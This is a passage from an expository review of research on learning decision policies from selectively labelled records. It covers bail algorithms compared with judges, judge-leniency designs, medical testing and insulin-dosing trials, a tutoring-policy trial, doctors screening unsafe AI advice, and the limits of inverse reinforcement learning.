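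The filled-in outcomes are too favourable if judges jailed people for good reasons that the record omits, such as a gang tattoo. To allow for this, the researchers made the worst-case assumption that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court if released. The policy then kept 58.3% of its gain in attendance and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, so it would still reduce missed court dates by about 14% or jailing by about 19%. The gains remain partly because most of the improvement in attendance comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore recorded.

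These gains are much larger than those Jung and colleagues estimated for their simple bail rule, but the two studies had different aims. The simple rule mostly reduced the use of bail, while the New York simulation was also meant to identify risky defendants whom judges had missed.

The gains were smaller in a national data set of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. Missed court dates and rearrests together fell by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing fell by 24.5% with no increase in either. The data didn't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't repeat the contraction test, and these figures depend on outcomes that were filled in rather than observed.

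A randomised trial doesn't completely solve the selective labels problem either. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a Wisconsin judge received algorithmic bail recommendations in a random selection of cases. The trial directly measures the effect of showing the judge a recommendation. It gives only a range for how well the algorithm would do alone, because the algorithm would have released some people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still conclude from this range that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge. The New York result therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for every risk score.

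### Race and serious crime

An algorithm that improves court attendance might do worse on something else that judges care about. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by measuring other outcomes under the policy that ranks all defendants.

The model predicted only missed court dates, but its decisions also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. People at high risk of missing court were more likely to commit other offences. A model trained to predict those three crimes cut their rate by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and still improved court attendance.

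The algorithm didn't use race, but facts in a criminal record can correlate with race. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people jailed by judges and 90.1% of those jailed by the algorithm. The researchers then ranked defendants within each racial group and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once the number jailed matched the judges'. This removed the increase with almost no loss in court attendance. Stricter limits lowered the minority share of the jail population below the judges' level while still improving attendance.

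Crowded jails don't seem to explain the judges' choices, since the gains were similar when the algorithm had to match the city's release rate in each three-month period. Misjudging how much bail people could afford doesn't explain them either, because even among defendants released without bail, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time. But the data contained nothing on jobs or families, so judges may have released some people for reasons the study couldn't measure. Separating mistakes from such preferences takes further assumptions.

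### A copy of the judges that does better

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, without using any information about who missed court. They then repeated the contraction exercise, this time jailing the people who, according to the model, judges were most likely to jail.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Fall in missed dates at 6.6 points of extra jailing | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
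|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of defendants' risk | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Imitating human decisions achieved half of the possible reduction in jailing and about a third of the possible additional reduction in missed court dates. Learning from outcomes achieved the rest.

The result resembles Goldberg's finding that models of psychologists were more accurate than the psychologists. Averaging across many judges could explain part of it, so the researchers also trained a separate model on each judge with at least 5,000 cases. These models outperformed the actual judges too. The most likely explanation is that judges gave too much weight to things outside the record, such as their own mood or a defendant's manner. If those things had been useful, a model without access to them should have done worse.

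### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors make a similar decision when they choose whom to test for a heart attack. Only tested patients have a result, and doctors may choose them for reasons missing from the record, such as how ill they look. Unlike jailed defendants, however, untested patients can still have later health problems that appear in the record.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from its predictions. They then used health outcomes to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or had information the model lacked. They found that doctors both tested patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test others who were predictably at high risk.

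The claim about low-risk patients is easier to support with ordinary records. If doctors have useful private information, the low-risk patients they test should be the most worrying in that group. If even these patients rarely benefit, testing the others is unlikely to help. The claim about high-risk patients is harder to establish because doctors may have had a good reason not to test someone. A later heart attack shows that the patient was at risk, but not that a test would have improved the outcome.

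Differences between shifts provide a test of both claims. Some shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't usually choose when to fall ill according to who is working. The invented figures below show the logic, with 1,000 patients in each row:

| Predicted risk | Shift | Tested | Serious problems later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tests less | 50 | 10 |
| Low | Tests more | 110 | 10 |
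| High | Tests less | 400 | 150 |
| High | Tests more | 600 | 120 |

For low-risk patients, 60 extra tests prevent no serious problems, which is evidence of over-testing. For high-risk patients, 200 extra tests prevent 30 serious problems, which is evidence of under-testing.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that comparing real shifts with different testing rates confirmed their findings. The comparison could still mislead if shifts with more testing also provided better care in other ways, as attentive teams might have in the vasopressin study.

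Doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, so paying them less for tests might reduce waste but could also discourage tests that high-risk patients need. Incentives alone can't easily explain both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and rely too heavily on typical symptoms such as chest pain.

### Many judges with few cases each

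A court may have dozens of judges, and a patent office has far more examiners. Researchers usually extend the two-judge calculation to these settings with two-stage least squares, using each decision-maker's observed leniency as the instrument. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain why this can reintroduce the selection bias the design is supposed to remove.

Suppose every judge releases half of all defendants in the long run, but each has only five cases in the data. If a judge's release rate includes the defendant's own case, it will average 60% for released defendants (their own release plus half of the other four) and 40% for jailed ones. The judges seem to differ in leniency, but this difference only reflects the decision in each defendant's own case, including the effect of anything hidden that influenced it.

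The bias remaining in two-stage least squares is approximately the bias of an ordinary comparison divided by the F statistic, which measures how strongly assignment predicts treatment. If an ordinary comparison is wrong by ten points and F is 5, two-stage least squares will be wrong by about two points.

The remedy is to leave each person out when calculating their own judge's leniency. In the example, the average is then 50% for both released and jailed defendants, and the false difference disappears. Some older leave-one-out methods bring the problem back when the analyst adjusts for many courthouses or time periods, because the adjustment puts each person's own treatment back into the calculation. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which leaves the person out of every step, including the adjustment. It estimates how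 lenient each decision-maker is relative to others who could have had the case.

They applied it to an earlier study of whether winning a patent makes start-up firms more inventive. They again found that firms that won patents went on to file more applications, but the size and precision of the estimates depended on the method.

### Do judges rank people in the same order?

The design assumes that a more lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would, plus some others. The UJIVE correction deals with noise in measured leniency and doesn't address this assumption, but researchers can partly check it from the outcomes. In the two-judge court, apart from chance, the lenient judge should have at least as many released defendants who miss court as the strict judge, and at least as many who attend. If her 800 releases had led to only 50 missed dates, compared with his 60, at least one of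 the design's conditions must have failed.

Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, turn comparisons of this kind into a formal test and prove that it uses all the information in the data that could reveal a violation of the design's assumptions. The test rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession in court data from a 2018 study by Stevenson. They take random assignment as given, so either monotonicity or exclusion must have failed. Judges may rank defendants differently, or they may influence outcomes through other decisions, such as fines and community service.

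Passing the test doesn't prove that the conditions hold. The original two-judge table passes, and it would look the same if the lenient judge were harder on drug cases. Courts where several judges rule on the same case offer more direct evidence, because researchers can see the disagreements. A 2026 study by Sigstad found violations of monotonicity in these courts too.

These results cast doubt on estimates such as the 30% risk for defendants on whom the two judges disagree. Such estimates can sometimes still be justified under a weaker condition, average monotonicity, which requires only that each defendant's chance of release tends to rise with the judge's leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test this condition. Contraction needs neither condition, since it compares two complete sets of outcomes and allows judges to rank people in different orders.

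### When the data give one answer and when they give a range

A court that wants to change its practice may not need to know the risk of the people on whom its judges disagree. It needs the value of a specific policy. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, provide a way to calculate it without assuming monotonicity. In the two-judge court, three policies for the strict judge's 1,000 defendants would have these results:

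| Policy | Missed court dates |
|---|---|
| Give the cases to the lenient judge | 120 |
| Release everyone | 120 to 320 |
| Order the strict judge to release 80% | 60 to 260 |

Reassigning the cases to the lenient judge gives a single answer because the record shows what happens when she decides similar cases. This assumes that she would decide the same way with twice as many cases.

If every defendant were released, between 120 and 320 of every 1,000 would miss court. The lenient judge released 800 of every 1,000, and 120 of those missed court. The record has no outcomes for the other 200, so anywhere from none to all of them might miss court.

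The order to release 80% is harder to evaluate, although it would give both judges the same release rate. The strict judge would have to choose 200 more people to release, and he might choose exactly those whom the lenient judge would jail. The record would then contain no evidence of how the newly released people would behave.

Assuming monotonicity wouldn't narrow either range, because it describes how the judges rank defendants now, not whom the strict judge would pick under the order. Kolesár and colleagues prove that monotonicity adds nothing whenever one of the two possible outcomes is known in advance. That condition holds here because jailed defendants can't miss court.

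Assuming a limit on how much the judges disagree narrows the range. Suppose that, with equal release rates, the two judges would disagree about at most 100 of every 1,000 defendants. Each would then release at most 50 people whom the other would jail. Swapping 50 people can change the lenient judge's 120 missed dates by at most 50 in either direction, so the order would lead to between 70 and 170 missed dates. If the judges would agree completely, it would lead to 120.

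Kolesár and colleagues applied their method to bail judges in New York. The data implied that if judges released everyone, the newly released defendants would have a higher rate of misconduct than those whom judges already release. But under a quota requiring the strictest 90% of judges to match the most lenient 10%, any rate of misconduct among the newly released was possible without further assumptions. The researchers got a useful range only after they used panels of judges in São Paulo to estimate how often judges disagree, and those panels may be a poor guide to New York judges.

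One study examined Massachusetts prosecutors' decisions not to pursue minor offences. The records gave a single estimate of the effect of reassigning cases to the most lenient prosecutors, which was a fall in later crime. Concluding that a quota would also reduce crime required assuming either an implausible amount of agreement between prosecutors or limits on how much the effect varies between people. Whether old records are enough to evaluate a policy can therefore depend on how a court or prosecutor's office carries it out.

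All these estimates also assume that a policy affects people only by changing their own treatment. If releasing more defendants weakened deterrence, crime could rise among people who are not in the data.

### Cases on which everyone agrees

Differences between decision-makers are most useful where their choices are inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes this argument about hiring. If recruiters sometimes interview people they would usually reject, an algorithm can learn that some of those people are good candidates. But the algorithm will reproduce the recruiters' bias or make it worse if they choose too consistently.

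Where every judge makes the same decision, leniency designs provide no evidence about the alternative. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling this gap with the experts' decisions when there is reason to think their agreement comes from expertise. The algorithm would imitate judges where they agree, for example by recommending jail for a type of defendant whom they all jail, and learn from outcomes in the remaining cases. This could prevent it from releasing someone whom every judge recognises as dangerous, but it would also preserve a prejudice that every judge shares.

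## Evidence from trials and deployed systems

Leniency designs rely on courts assigning cases to judges by chance. In a trial, researchers apply a learned rule to people chosen at random, so the result includes how staff, patients or students respond. Good results on old records don't always carry over to real use. For example, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on retrospective data but worsened outcomes when deployed.

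### Insulin doses for hospital patients

Because insulin acts quickly, a trial of a dosing rule can produce results in days. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed a system called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It combines a patient model, which predicts how a patient's glucose will change, with a policy, which sets the doses. They trained the policy to imitate doctors' doses, to keep its own within a reasonable range. They also trained it on simulated treatment using the patient model, with rewards based on the predicted glucose.

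That restraint is useful because a policy trained on a faulty patient model can learn to exploit the model's errors, and this model was often wrong. Its predictions for test patients were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

Much of the early evidence measured agreement with doctors. In one test, an expert panel set the reference doses for 40 patients, and Wang and colleagues measured how far other recommendations were from them:

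| Source of the dose | Average distance from the panel's dose |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 units |
| Intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 units |

The system came closer to expert opinion than less experienced doctors did, but as in the sepsis studies, this agreement is not evidence of better results.

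Wang and colleagues then used RL-DITR to treat 16 patients. The patients' mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). But the trial had no comparison group, and these patients might have improved just as much under their usual doctors.

Several of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial of a system called iNCDSS, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, iNCDSS recommended insulin doses for 75 of them, and a doctor reviewed the recommendations on the morning round. Three senior endocrinologists, each with more than ten years' experience, set the doses for the other 74. All the patients wore a glucose sensor, but the doctors didn't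 use its readings to set doses.

| Measure | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 points (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| Time between 3.0 and 3.9 mmol/L | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Mean glucose (mmol/L) | 7.8 | 8.0 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.2) |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one. Ying and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of up to six percentage points of time in the target range, or about 86 minutes a day. The worst value in the 95% interval is a loss of 2.7 points, or 39 minutes, so iNCDSS met this criterion. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the system is better than the doctors.

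Patients' results varied more than the researchers had planned for, which widened the interval so much that the system would have failed if its estimate had been even one point below the doctors'.

Two other results offer only weak evidence in favour of iNCDSS. Glucose before breakfast was lower with iNCDSS (p = 0.04), but this was one of a dozen secondary comparisons. Patients in the iNCDSS group also received less insulin, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for starting doses. No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

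Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial came close to testing iNCDSS's own doses. Doctors still chose the type of insulin regimen and could reject any dose, but eight rejections are too few to show how much that safeguard matters.

The iNCDSS trial also doesn't show which way of learning works better. Ying and colleagues say the system used machine learning on health records, but they don't specify whether it learned from doctors' doses, glucose results or both. The result would be unsurprising in any of these cases, because a faithful copy of senior endocrinologists should control glucose about as well as they do, and a system that learned from outcomes might too. Finding out which works better would take a trial that treats one group of patients with each kind of system.

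If the result holds elsewhere, the system could be most useful in hospitals with few endocrinologists. But the trial took place on specialist wards and excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. Five days is also too short to measure the complications that glucose control is meant to prevent.

### Two teaching policies in one classroom

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) reports a trial that compared a policy trained on outcomes with one based on imitation. The trial used Pyrenees, a tutoring program that teaches probability to undergraduates. The policies decide whether a student solves a practice problem alone, studies a worked example, or solves the problem together with the program.

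Islam assigned students at random to three conditions:

- Conservative Q-learning: students chose a mode for each problem, and a policy trained to maximise learning gains overrode them when it disagreed. Its training data came from 2,716 students over 13 semesters.
- Imitation: students also chose, but the policy that could override them had learned from the choices of 244 earlier students over five semesters.
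- Random: the program picked the mode at random. Islam calls this condition "Expert" because experts had designed all three modes.

The imitation policy isn't pure imitation, because Islam gave more weight to the choices of students who had learned more:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−3z))

Here z is a student's learning gain relative to the average, in standard deviations. A student one standard deviation above average has a weight of 0.95, and a student one standard deviation below has a weight of 0.05. The approach resembles Aouali's weighted likelihood. Both policies in the classroom study therefore used outcomes, but in different ways.

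Islam measured learning mainly by normalised gain:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 60% to 84% has gained 24 of the 40 points available, or 0.6. Students with perfect scores at the start had nothing to gain, so Islam left out 35 of the 104 who finished. That left only 16 in the random condition, and Islam added 11 students from the previous year's course. The results were:

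| Condition | Students | Final test | Normalised gain | Hours of practice | Choices overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 26 | 90.8% | 0.69 | 1.52 | 28% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 27 | 84.2% | 0.49 | 1.11 | 67% |
| Random | 27 | 84.6% | 0.33 | 1.44 | – |

The imitation policy had the best average on all five measures of learning. Its lead over conservative Q-learning was statistically significant on only one, the final test score adjusted for the starting score, and only by a one-sided test (p = 0.048). A two-sided test would give p of about 0.10. Because the result was also not corrected for testing five measures, it is weak evidence that the imitation policy teaches better.

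Its lead over random assignment was significant on four of the five measures, again by one-sided tests. But normalised gain can exaggerate bad results. A student who drops from 90% to 60% has a gain of −3, and at least one student in the random condition had that gain. If that student's gain had been zero, the condition's average would have been 0.44 instead of 0.33. The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because of the students from the previous year.

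The policies assigned very different activities. After overrides, students in the imitation condition solved 82% of the problems alone, while those under conservative Q-learning studied worked examples for 77% and never worked together with the program. Students in the imitation condition also practised for 37% longer. Islam interprets the extra time as a sign of engagement, but solving a problem may also take longer than reading a solution. Either way, more practice in the same form as the test might explain the better scores.

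In theory, offline reinforcement learning has an advantage when data are plentiful and of mixed quality. Here it had 11 times as many students to learn from and still didn't do better than the other algorithm. That is a reason not to assume that a policy trained on outcomes will do better in practice. But the difference in training data makes it hard to compare the algorithms themselves, because they learned from different students and, in part, from different kinds of decisions. The tutoring program may have made many of the choices in the larger data set, while the smaller one contained only students' own choices.

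The overrides may also have changed what students wanted to do. When first given a choice, similar shares of students chose to solve the problem alone (51% in the imitation condition and 56% under conservative Q-learning). Over the next nine problems, the shares were 63% and 42%. If so, a policy that uses people's choices as evidence about them would be using choices it had influenced.

### Whether doctors catch dangerous advice

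Students had to accept an override, but doctors can usually reject a recommendation, and hospitals rely on this as a safeguard. Festor and colleagues tested the safeguard for sepsis treatment by asking 38 intensive-care doctors to treat simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse.

Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed fluids and vasopressors for the next hour. A screen then displayed a recommended dose with explanations, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, and made two of the six unsafe by recommending extreme doses. The doctors thought the advice came from a real AI system that had done well on past records but had not yet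 been tested on new patients.

| Response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for senior help or a second opinion | 57% | 36% |

Doctors either stopped the advice or asked for help in 92% of cases where the recommendation was unsafe. The abstract compares this with 29% for safe advice, but that figure leaves out requests for help. Counting only the doctors who stopped the advice, the fair comparison is 83% with 29%. Doctors asked for help in 40% of cases even before seeing any advice, so not every request was a response to a dangerous dose.

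About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead if no senior colleague had been involved, and about six would have gone ahead even if one had. The true risk could be higher, because real errors may be harder to spot than extreme doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have made the doctors look better at catching errors. Doctors on real wards also have more distractions and less time.

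Doctors can also reduce the benefit to patients by stopping safe recommendations. In the experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe and doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 287 of the 990 safe ones. If the safe recommendations were better than ordinary practice, patients would lose much of their benefit.

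This is a particular problem for a policy that learns from outcomes. Such a policy can improve on doctors' decisions only by sometimes recommending what they wouldn't have done, as the AI Clinician and OVISS do, and a good unexpected recommendation can look much like a dangerous one. A doctor who rejects every surprising dose avoids the system's worst errors but also loses the benefit of its best recommendations.

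*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) compares where doctors looked when an AI's advice was safe and when it was unsafe. The analysis covered the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could record. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704), but almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. There was no clear increase for any of the four explanations, which included the factors that had influenced the advice and its predicted effect on mortality, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

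The doctors rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from zero to four, but their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they looked at it. A hospital that only asked its doctors whether the explanations helped could easily get the wrong impression.

Colleagues can also weaken the safeguard. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe dose they had intended to stop.

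### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Bail courts have used algorithmic advice long enough to provide evidence from outside experiments. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges have received risk scores since the mid-2000s. The version they examined, used from 2016 to early 2020, assigns points for facts such as age and previous convictions. Judges see one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation that they can override.

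A judge may override the algorithm only because they want to release more people than its designers did, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the researchers ask how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 75% with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cut-off will get the same results as the algorithm.

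Selective labels are again a problem, because some of the people the algorithm would release were in jail. To estimate how they would have behaved, the researchers use the near-random assignment of judges. Suppose the algorithm would release everyone with a score below a certain level. Among these defendants, 12% of those released by judges who release 70% commit misconduct. The rate is 13% for judges who release 80% and 14% for judges who release 90%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives 15%, the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate. The researchers repeat this for different score levels to compare the algorithm with every judge.

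The method assumes that the line continues beyond the most lenient judges, but not that judges rank defendants in the same order. Without using the random assignment, and with no assumption about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The results were similar when the researchers drew the line in other ways, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for everyone else.

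In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its usual level, at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The better judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. They weren't more experienced, and they didn't differ noticeably in demographics, politics or release rates. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar in the record, so they probably did better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked.

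Angelova and colleagues trained models to predict the judges' decisions from recorded facts. The less accurate judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, as Goldberg's psychologists and the New York judges had, while the more accurate judges did better than their models. Imitating these judges with a model would therefore improve on most of them, but it would lose the knowledge that makes a few of them worth consulting.

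The researchers also found that the less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the defendant's file. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

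Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. They were also much more likely to order help, such as counselling or addiction treatment, for the people they released. If that help prevented misconduct, it accounts for part of their advantage.

These results apply to one risk score, and the Wisconsin trial of a different score suggested the opposite. Also, the judges in Angelova and colleagues' comparison had seen the algorithm's advice before deciding, so the comparison measures the value of their overrides, not how well they would decide without help.

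Recommendations can influence judges for reasons other than the information they contain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it. Judges can then agree with an algorithm more often without being more convinced that it is right.

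A court could let its better judges override the algorithm and ask the others to follow it, which would be a form of learned deferral that selects by judge instead of by case. Identifying the better judges is hard, though. Misconduct in the city was about 16%, so for a judge with 500 released defendants, chance alone gives the misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, two-thirds of the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. A court would need to check its selection on later cases before relying on it.

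## Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

A judge who overrides a bail algorithm may be bad at predicting who will miss court, or may care about something else. So far the analyst has avoided having to determine which by choosing the outcome, such as recovery, court attendance or time in a glucose range. If analysts could infer people's aims from the record, they could design a rule that serves those aims without repeating people's mistakes.

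Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function, a numerical statement of how good each outcome is, from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for the best policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the inferred reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate an expert only needs a reward function that produces good behaviour. Someone who wants to know what people value needs one that matches their actual preferences, which is much harder.

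### The noisy-rational model

Working back from choices to rewards requires a model of how people choose. If the analyst assumes that people always pick the best option, a single slip can contradict the model. Most researchers therefore use the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

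Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s according to the person's own reward function. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Choices are random when β = 0, and the person almost always takes the best action when β is large.

With two actions, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value. In the two-doctor hospital, Doctor A treated 80% of both mild and severe patients. The odds are four to one, and the logarithm of four is about 1.39. Suppose A's reward is r for each recovery plus c for giving the treatment. Treatment raises recovery by 20 points in severe patients and lowers it by 10 in mild ones, so:

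β(0.2r + c) = 1.39

β(−0.1r + c) = 1.39

The only solution has r = 0. According to the model, Doctor A doesn't care whether patients recover and simply likes treating them. The same calculation for Doctor B, who treated 20% of each group, gives r = 0 and a dislike of treating. Both conclusions could be false, because the choices are also consistent with A caring only about recovery and wrongly believing that the drug helps everyone equally, and with B wrongly believing that it harms everyone.

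The model also can't separate β from the size of the rewards, because only their product appears in the formula. That ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R), which is all an observer sees.

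Take a doctor who treats every severe patient and no mild ones. At least four pairs of planner and reward produce exactly this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | Recovery is good |
| Takes the worst action | Recovery is bad |
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | Any reward, or none |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Treating severe patients and leaving mild ones untreated are good in themselves |

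The second row describes the anti-rational agent, who pursues −R as badly as possible and therefore acts just like someone who pursues R as well as possible.

The third row proves the general theorem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner may ignore the reward. More data can't resolve this ambiguity, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Some older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning disappear if the observer watches a rational person in enough different environments, but this one remains.

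They then ask how badly a system could serve someone whose reward it doesn't know, measured by its policy's regret under the true reward R. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues gives a lower limit for any policy π:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose the system must choose once between two treatments, each with a reward between −1 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the system always picks the first treatment, its regret is 2 when the first is worth −1 and the second is worth 1. Tossing a coin halves the worst-case regret to 1, and no policy can do better. This worst case allows for every conceivable reward function, including some that nobody would believe a patient had. Excluding those requires an assumption about people that can't be inferred from their behaviour.

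### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so describing the pair takes at least about as much code as describing the policy.
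2. Given the policy, a few extra lines produce a degenerate pair, such as the planner that ignores rewards.
3. Degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
4. A realistic pair must also specify which actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. It is probably longer.

The last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time, so any particular judgement adds information beyond what the policy contains. But even without this step, simplicity fails to identify the preferences, because (−p, −R) differs from (p, R) by only two minus signs and is therefore nearly as simple.

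The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the true pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. Even in these languages, the pairs' lengths can differ by up to a constant number of bits. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter pair about 1,000 times as probable. That pair need not be the true one, and choosing the language to ensure that it is would assume the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the problem remains when a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

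### Assumptions and richer evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. One example is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-rational doctor, but not the doctor who enjoys treating or the one who overrates the drug.

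Seeing how a person reached a decision could help an observer infer what they wanted, but that process is hard to interpret. In one example, Alice has a poker hand that only four tens could beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read its code to see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would have to know what each variable stood for, and a brain has no labelled variables.

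Analysts can also ask people what they prefer, but they then need a model of how people answer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied methods that ask people to compare two short sequences of behaviour. Most such methods assume that people prefer the sequence with the higher total reward. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first has lost no reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

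People may compare sequences of decisions by regret, meaning how far each sequence departs from the best decisions, rather than by total reward. The regret model predicted real people's comparisons better and led to policies that served them better. If people compare by regret, an analyst with unlimited comparisons can provably find a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. The total-reward model doesn't guarantee this in several settings. The proof for the regret model still relies on the normative assumption that people recognise good decisions when they see them. Recorded outcomes also provide evidence, because they can show whether a choice achieved its apparent aim.

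### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build specific human weaknesses into their model of how a person plans and infer them together with the person's preferences. One weakness is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). A person who discounts this way will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

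In the main scenario, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. An identical donut shop was closer to her starting point. If she preferred donuts, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she preferred the cafe, she should have kept walking.

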